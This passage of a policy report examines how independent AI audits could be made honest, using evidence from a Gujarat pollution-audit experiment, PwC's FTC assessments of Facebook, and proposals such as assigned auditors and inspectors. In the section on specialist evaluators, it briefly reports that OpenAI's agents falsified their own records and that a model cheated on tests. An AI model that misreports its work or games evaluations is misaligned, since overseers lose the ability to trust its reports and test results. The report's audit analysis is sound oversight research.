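METR took no fee for its investigation at OpenAI, but OpenAI still controlled what METR could publish, and METR wanted to stay on good terms with the company. Most auditors are in a weaker position, because the company they examine also chooses and pays them.

### The parts of independence

An auditor is independent if the auditee can't reward or punish it for its conclusions. This depends on who pays the auditor, who chooses it, who controls the audit's scope and publication, and where the auditor's staff may work afterwards.

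Payment can influence an auditor even when the fee doesn't depend on the result, because a firm that wants next year's contract has a reason to please the client. The firm may also earn money from the client in other ways. Desai argues that readers should question the objectivity of a firm that helped design the controls it is judging.

A company that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one. If nine out of ten audit firms are strict, the company can hire the tenth, and the other nine will notice that they lose work by being strict. A company that controls the audit's scope can get a favourable report even from a strict auditor by excluding its worst system. If it controls publication, it can commission several audits and release only the most favourable. Auditors who hope to work for the company later also have a personal reason not to offend it.

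An auditor can be independent in some of these respects and not in others. Platforms pay their auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act, but the law sets the scope and requires publication. The Illinois and California rules described earlier restrict fees and financial ties but let the company choose its auditor.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how much these arrangements matter comes from factories in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

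The system's rules included sensible safeguards. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. But plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost about $800 at a typical textile plant. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

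The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the usual one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
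- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate earned $700.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers rechecked plants under the usual system. They found that 59% of readings for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, were above the legal limit. The auditors had reported only 7% above it and placed most of their readings just below it.

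| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants in the reform, so the drop was not simply due to better auditors moving to the reformed system.

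About six months after the last audits, the reformed plants also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, a research network that several of the researchers belong to, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

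The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They probably did so because honest reports were likely to bring them costly penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

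Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the reform's four parts, because every reformed plant received all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but the researchers had not randomised when the payments started. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. In 2015 Gujarat introduced software that assigns auditors at random across the state, and plants now pay a fixed fee for the audit.

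### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's experience suggests that professional rules may not be enough for AI audits when the company being audited can choose a lenient auditor. Auditors in Gujarat were already subject to certification, compulsory rotation and a penalty for false reports, yet they still reported plants as clean when they were not. Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from credit ratings in the United States, where agencies paid by the companies they rated gave different ratings from an agency paid by investors. The gap was wider where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

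Back-checks would be harder to copy. Two engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney, and a second auditor who recounts a hiring tool's selection rates should get the same answer as the first. But two competent evaluators could disagree about whether a model can help design a weapon. If a regulator paid them according to how well they agreed, both might choose familiar tests and avoid the unusual ones most likely to reveal something new.

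Gujarat also had dozens of certified audit firms, while few organisations can test frontier models. Choosing randomly among three firms would still stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, but one of the three might have a conflict of interest or lack the right skills. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they need time to learn a client's business, as they would with AI developers.

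The regulator in Gujarat acted on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, it had disconnected the utilities of about one plant in ten. A more honest audit of an AI company may change little if no regulator, customer or investor responds to a bad result.

### What PwC's assessments of Facebook missed

A 2012 order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an outsider assess it every two years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC. In its 2017 report, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness", according to EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained a redacted copy. By then Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained the personal data of 87 million Facebook users.

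The dates make PwC's failure look slightly different from how critics often describe it. The report covered February 2015 to February 2017. Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) explains that an app had collected the data in 2014, before that period began. But Facebook learned in late 2015 that the app's developer had sold the data to Cambridge Analytica, so an assessor testing how Facebook dealt with misuse by outside developers had good reason to examine that case. The redacted report doesn't show whether PwC knew about it.

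The design of the assessments probably contributed to the failure. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, reviewed the redacted reports on Facebook and Google. Both companies had chosen engagements in which management makes statements about its own programme and the accountant tests them. Facebook's management had also written the criteria. Gray quotes a security expert who compared a similar arrangement to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar.

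The resulting tests could be very easy to pass. Google's assessment had just seven points, including that the company had a written privacy programme and employees working on it. The companies appeared not to have mapped where users' data went, though Gray could not see the redacted passages. A map would have been useful at Facebook, where the problem was data leaving through outside apps. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* says that a company could change the standard from one assessment to the next, as Facebook did, and that written policies often counted as evidence.

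PwC did find problems at other times. In 2013 it tested Facebook's partnerships with Microsoft and the maker of BlackBerry phones, and found "limited evidence" that Facebook had checked how these companies used its data. The public learned of this only in 2018, from a letter to a US senator, according to Engadget's *Facebook didn't check how phone makers handled the user data it shared* (2018).

PwC's next report, in June 2019, was much harsher. PwC found that Facebook had no properly designed process for handling privacy incidents, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. PwC could not complete the work but wrote that, if it had, it would have judged the controls ineffective. By then the scandal was public and the FTC was investigating, so the change may reflect closer scrutiny more than worse controls.

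In July 2019 the FTC (2019) imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook and wrote stricter rules for the assessor. The assessor must gather and test its own evidence and must not rely primarily on what managers say, and Facebook may not mislead the assessor. According to an FTC fact sheet, only the agency and an independent committee of Facebook's board can approve or remove the assessor, who also meets the committee every quarter without management present and sends reports to the FTC.

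MLex reported that the next assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, said it had not relied on management's assertions. Protiviti credited Facebook with laying the foundations for improvement but identified several gaps and weaknesses. In 2023 the FTC cited those findings when it accused Meta, Facebook's parent company, of breaking the order. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, objected that the FTC was relying on a two-year-old report when a newer one was due. Still, the FTC had received a critical report and used it, which had not happened with PwC's finding in 2013. One case can't establish that the new rules made the difference, since Protiviti also knew how badly the earlier assessments had damaged PwC's reputation.

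### Accountants, specialists and government inspectors

| | Accounting firms | Specialist evaluators | Government inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Strong on records and controls, weaker on frontier models | Strong on testing models, less experienced in compliance audits | Strong on law, with technical skill that varies by agency |
| Independence rules | Detailed professional rules | Mainly their own policies and contracts | No fee from the company, but open to political pressure |
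| Liability | Clients can sue, and licensing bodies can discipline them | Depends largely on the contract | Courts can review decisions, but suing over a missed fault is hard |
| Capacity | Large | Small | Limited by public budgets |
| Power to compel | Only where a contract or law grants access | Only where a contract or law grants access | Often set out in law |

The argument for using accounting firms is that they have experience checking organisations against written criteria. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that Illinois requires exactly this kind of audit. They expect the firms to find it easy to hire technical staff but harder to combine that expertise with their auditing methods. Under ISAE 3000, an accountant may use an outside expert but must assess the expert's competence and objectivity, and remains responsible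 for the conclusion.

Large accounting firms already do some of this work. Ernst & Young audited Google Play and BDO audited X under the Digital Services Act, and auditors gave most platforms an unfavourable overall opinion even though the platforms were paying them. The certification that the US accounting institute launched in October 2026 combines a SOC 2 examination with technical tests of AI agents, which Desai reports will be repeated every quarter. The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the competence and procedures of bodies that certify companies' AI management under ISO/IEC 42001, but such a certificate doesn't establish that a particular model is safe.

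Specialist evaluators can find things that an accountant would probably miss. METR and Redwood discovered that OpenAI's agents had falsified their own records, and METR noticed before GPT-5.6 Sol's release that the model tended to cheat. An accountant could confirm that a developer had run every test it promised without realising that the model had cheated on them. But there are few specialists, and many depend on the developers for access, credits or research partnerships. Malackowski and Malackowski write that Illinois law forbids such relationships. This seems too broad, because the Act bars financial interests, not all cooperation. Whether free credits count as a financial interest will depend on how the state interprets the Act.

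Government inspectors have the strongest claim to independence and can often demand evidence that a company would rather keep private. They can also impose penalties, as the FTC did. But inspectors don't always use their powers well. Gray notes that the FTC could have asked Facebook for the material behind PwC's assessments, and that the company would have had ten days to respond. New York City's enforcement department missed most of the potential violations in the bias audits it reviewed.

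These strengths suggest dividing the work. A government agency could appoint the auditors and obtain the evidence, an accounting firm could check records and controls, and a specialist could test the models. One lead auditor would be needed, because otherwise each team might assume that another had examined a problem not clearly assigned to any of them.

### A profession that does not yet exist

Malackowski and Malackowski object that the Illinois Act sets qualifications for auditors but creates no licence, registry or disciplinary board, and so "describes a profession that does not exist". NetChoice, a technology trade association, asked the governor to veto the bill or remove the audit requirement, arguing that the timetable was unworkable and that auditors lacked the infrastructure for the work.

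*Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, replies that audits don't begin until 2028 and that a legal requirement will encourage people to develop the missing expertise. It also calls the audit fairly modest, because it covers only compliance with the developer's own framework. This narrow scope makes the timetable more realistic, but it could also let the first auditors meet the law's requirements without developing the skills needed for harder questions.

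Malackowski and Malackowski don't see the gap as a flaw in the law either. They point out that the US securities laws of 1933 and 1934 helped build the modern auditing profession. The comparison is encouraging about the long run but less so about the first few years, when auditors will lack settled methods and customers may not know which firms to trust. California's registry of AI auditors will fill part of the gap from 2029.

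Many participants in this debate have something to gain from its outcome. Malackowski and Malackowski founded a company that sells AI assurance, and Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which also sells it. NetChoice represents technology companies that could face the cost of new rules. Hoofnagle's *Assessing the FTC's Privacy Assessments* (2016) describes the privacy assessments that regulators require as a lucrative and growing business for accounting and security firms. Their arguments may still be right, but these interests are a reason to prefer evidence such as the Gujarat experiment to a firm's own view of how much auditing society needs.

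### Whether a weak audit is worse than none

Some critics argue that a weak audit can do more harm than no audit, because it gives people false confidence. The evidence for the argument's four premises varies in strength.

*A weak audit can provide little information.* In Gujarat, 59 of every 100 particle readings under the usual system were really above the limit, but auditors reported only seven as above it. Even if all seven were correct, 52 of the 93 readings reported as compliant, or 56%, were really above the limit. A clean report should therefore have lowered the estimated chance of excess pollution from 59% to no lower than 56%. PwC's finding about phone makers shows that some weak audits are more informative than this.

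Readers trust the audit more than they should. Hoofnagle writes that many policymakers wrongly believe privacy assessments are as rigorous as formal audits. FTC officials also told the press that auditors would make sure Facebook and Google kept their privacy promises, but the assessments did far less than that. One reply is that the solution is clearer reporting, not fewer audits. If a report states prominently that management chose the criteria, a careful reader can give it less weight. That helps a regulator or a large customer more than an ordinary user, who may hear only that the company passed.

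*Misplaced trust leads people to take fewer precautions.* Gray suggests that consumers may share more information online if they think a regulator is protecting them, but does not measure this effect. There is some evidence that an audit can shield a company from regulators. Gray notes that in a 2015 case, one FTC commissioner argued that the agency should not fault a company's data security after an outside assessor had approved it. But PwC's favourable report did not stop the FTC from reopening its case against Facebook.

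Whether people would be better protected without a weak audit depends on what would replace it. A weak private audit could do real harm if it takes the place of a regulator's own inspection. If nobody would otherwise look, even a weak audit forces the company to collect some records and gives reformers something to improve. Gujarat's regulator made its existing audits more honest instead of abolishing them, and the FTC similarly rewrote Facebook's assessments. New York City's hiring law is a less hopeful example. The Center for Democracy and Technology describes it as apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

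The argument is therefore stronger against audits that replace other scrutiny or give a company legal protection than against modest audits that state their limits plainly. No study has measured whether people take more risks with an AI system after reading that it passed a weak audit. Researchers could test this by giving several groups the same description of a system, telling some only that it had been audited and explaining the audit's limits to the others.

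### Remedies

After accounting scandals in the early 2000s, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to supervise the auditors of listed companies. The board decides who may audit these companies, investigates bad work and imposes fines. A similar body for AI could re-examine finished audits, including those that nobody had complained about.

The value of such an inspector depends on how often it checks. Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $1 million a year from an AI developer and hopes to keep the contract for five more years. If a critical report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points, the firm would lose an expected $2 million by reporting honestly. An inspector who re-examines 20% of audits, and recognises a softened report half the time, would catch the firm 10% of the time. The penalty would then have to exceed $20 million to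 make softening the report unprofitable, compared with $4 million if the inspector re-examined every audit. There are so few frontier developers that checking every audit could be practical, provided the inspector could hire skilled enough people.

Pooled fees and assigned auditors reduce the auditor's incentive to be lenient. Developers would pay into a common fund, and a public agency would choose each auditor and pay it from the fund. Duflo and colleagues explain that these measures work best together because a company that still chooses its auditor can look for a lenient one even if a central fund pays, and an assigned auditor may skip the work if the fee is too low. The agency would have to set higher fees for audits of more complicated developers, and companies would need a way to challenge an incompetent auditor without being able to dismiss a critical one.

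A simpler option is to let the company propose an auditor and give a regulator the power to reject or remove that auditor, much as the FTC did with Facebook. The company would have more say than under a central fund, but the system would need less administration. Illinois could adopt this option without waiting for a large pool of qualified auditors.

Accreditation can keep out people who lack the necessary skills, and ISO/IEC 42006 gives accreditation bodies requirements to check certifiers against. Accreditation does much less to correct auditors' incentives. Gujarat's auditors had the required degrees and certificates, and PwC was one of the most established audit firms in the world. Accreditation would probably help most with AI if the accrediting body also re-examined completed audits and withdrew accreditation from firms that did them badly. The body should also keep its fees affordable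 for specialist evaluators, which are often small firms.

Auditors may also need legal protection. A small evaluator that reports a serious danger could face an expensive lawsuit from a developer that disputes the finding or claims a breach of confidentiality. The law could protect auditors who report honestly, use reasonable methods and disclose their conflicts of interest, and could let them report urgent dangers to a regulator even if they have signed a confidentiality agreement. It should not protect an auditor who approves a system without doing the work, because the threat of being sued for a careless favourable report is one of the few reasons auditors have to resist a client who wants one.
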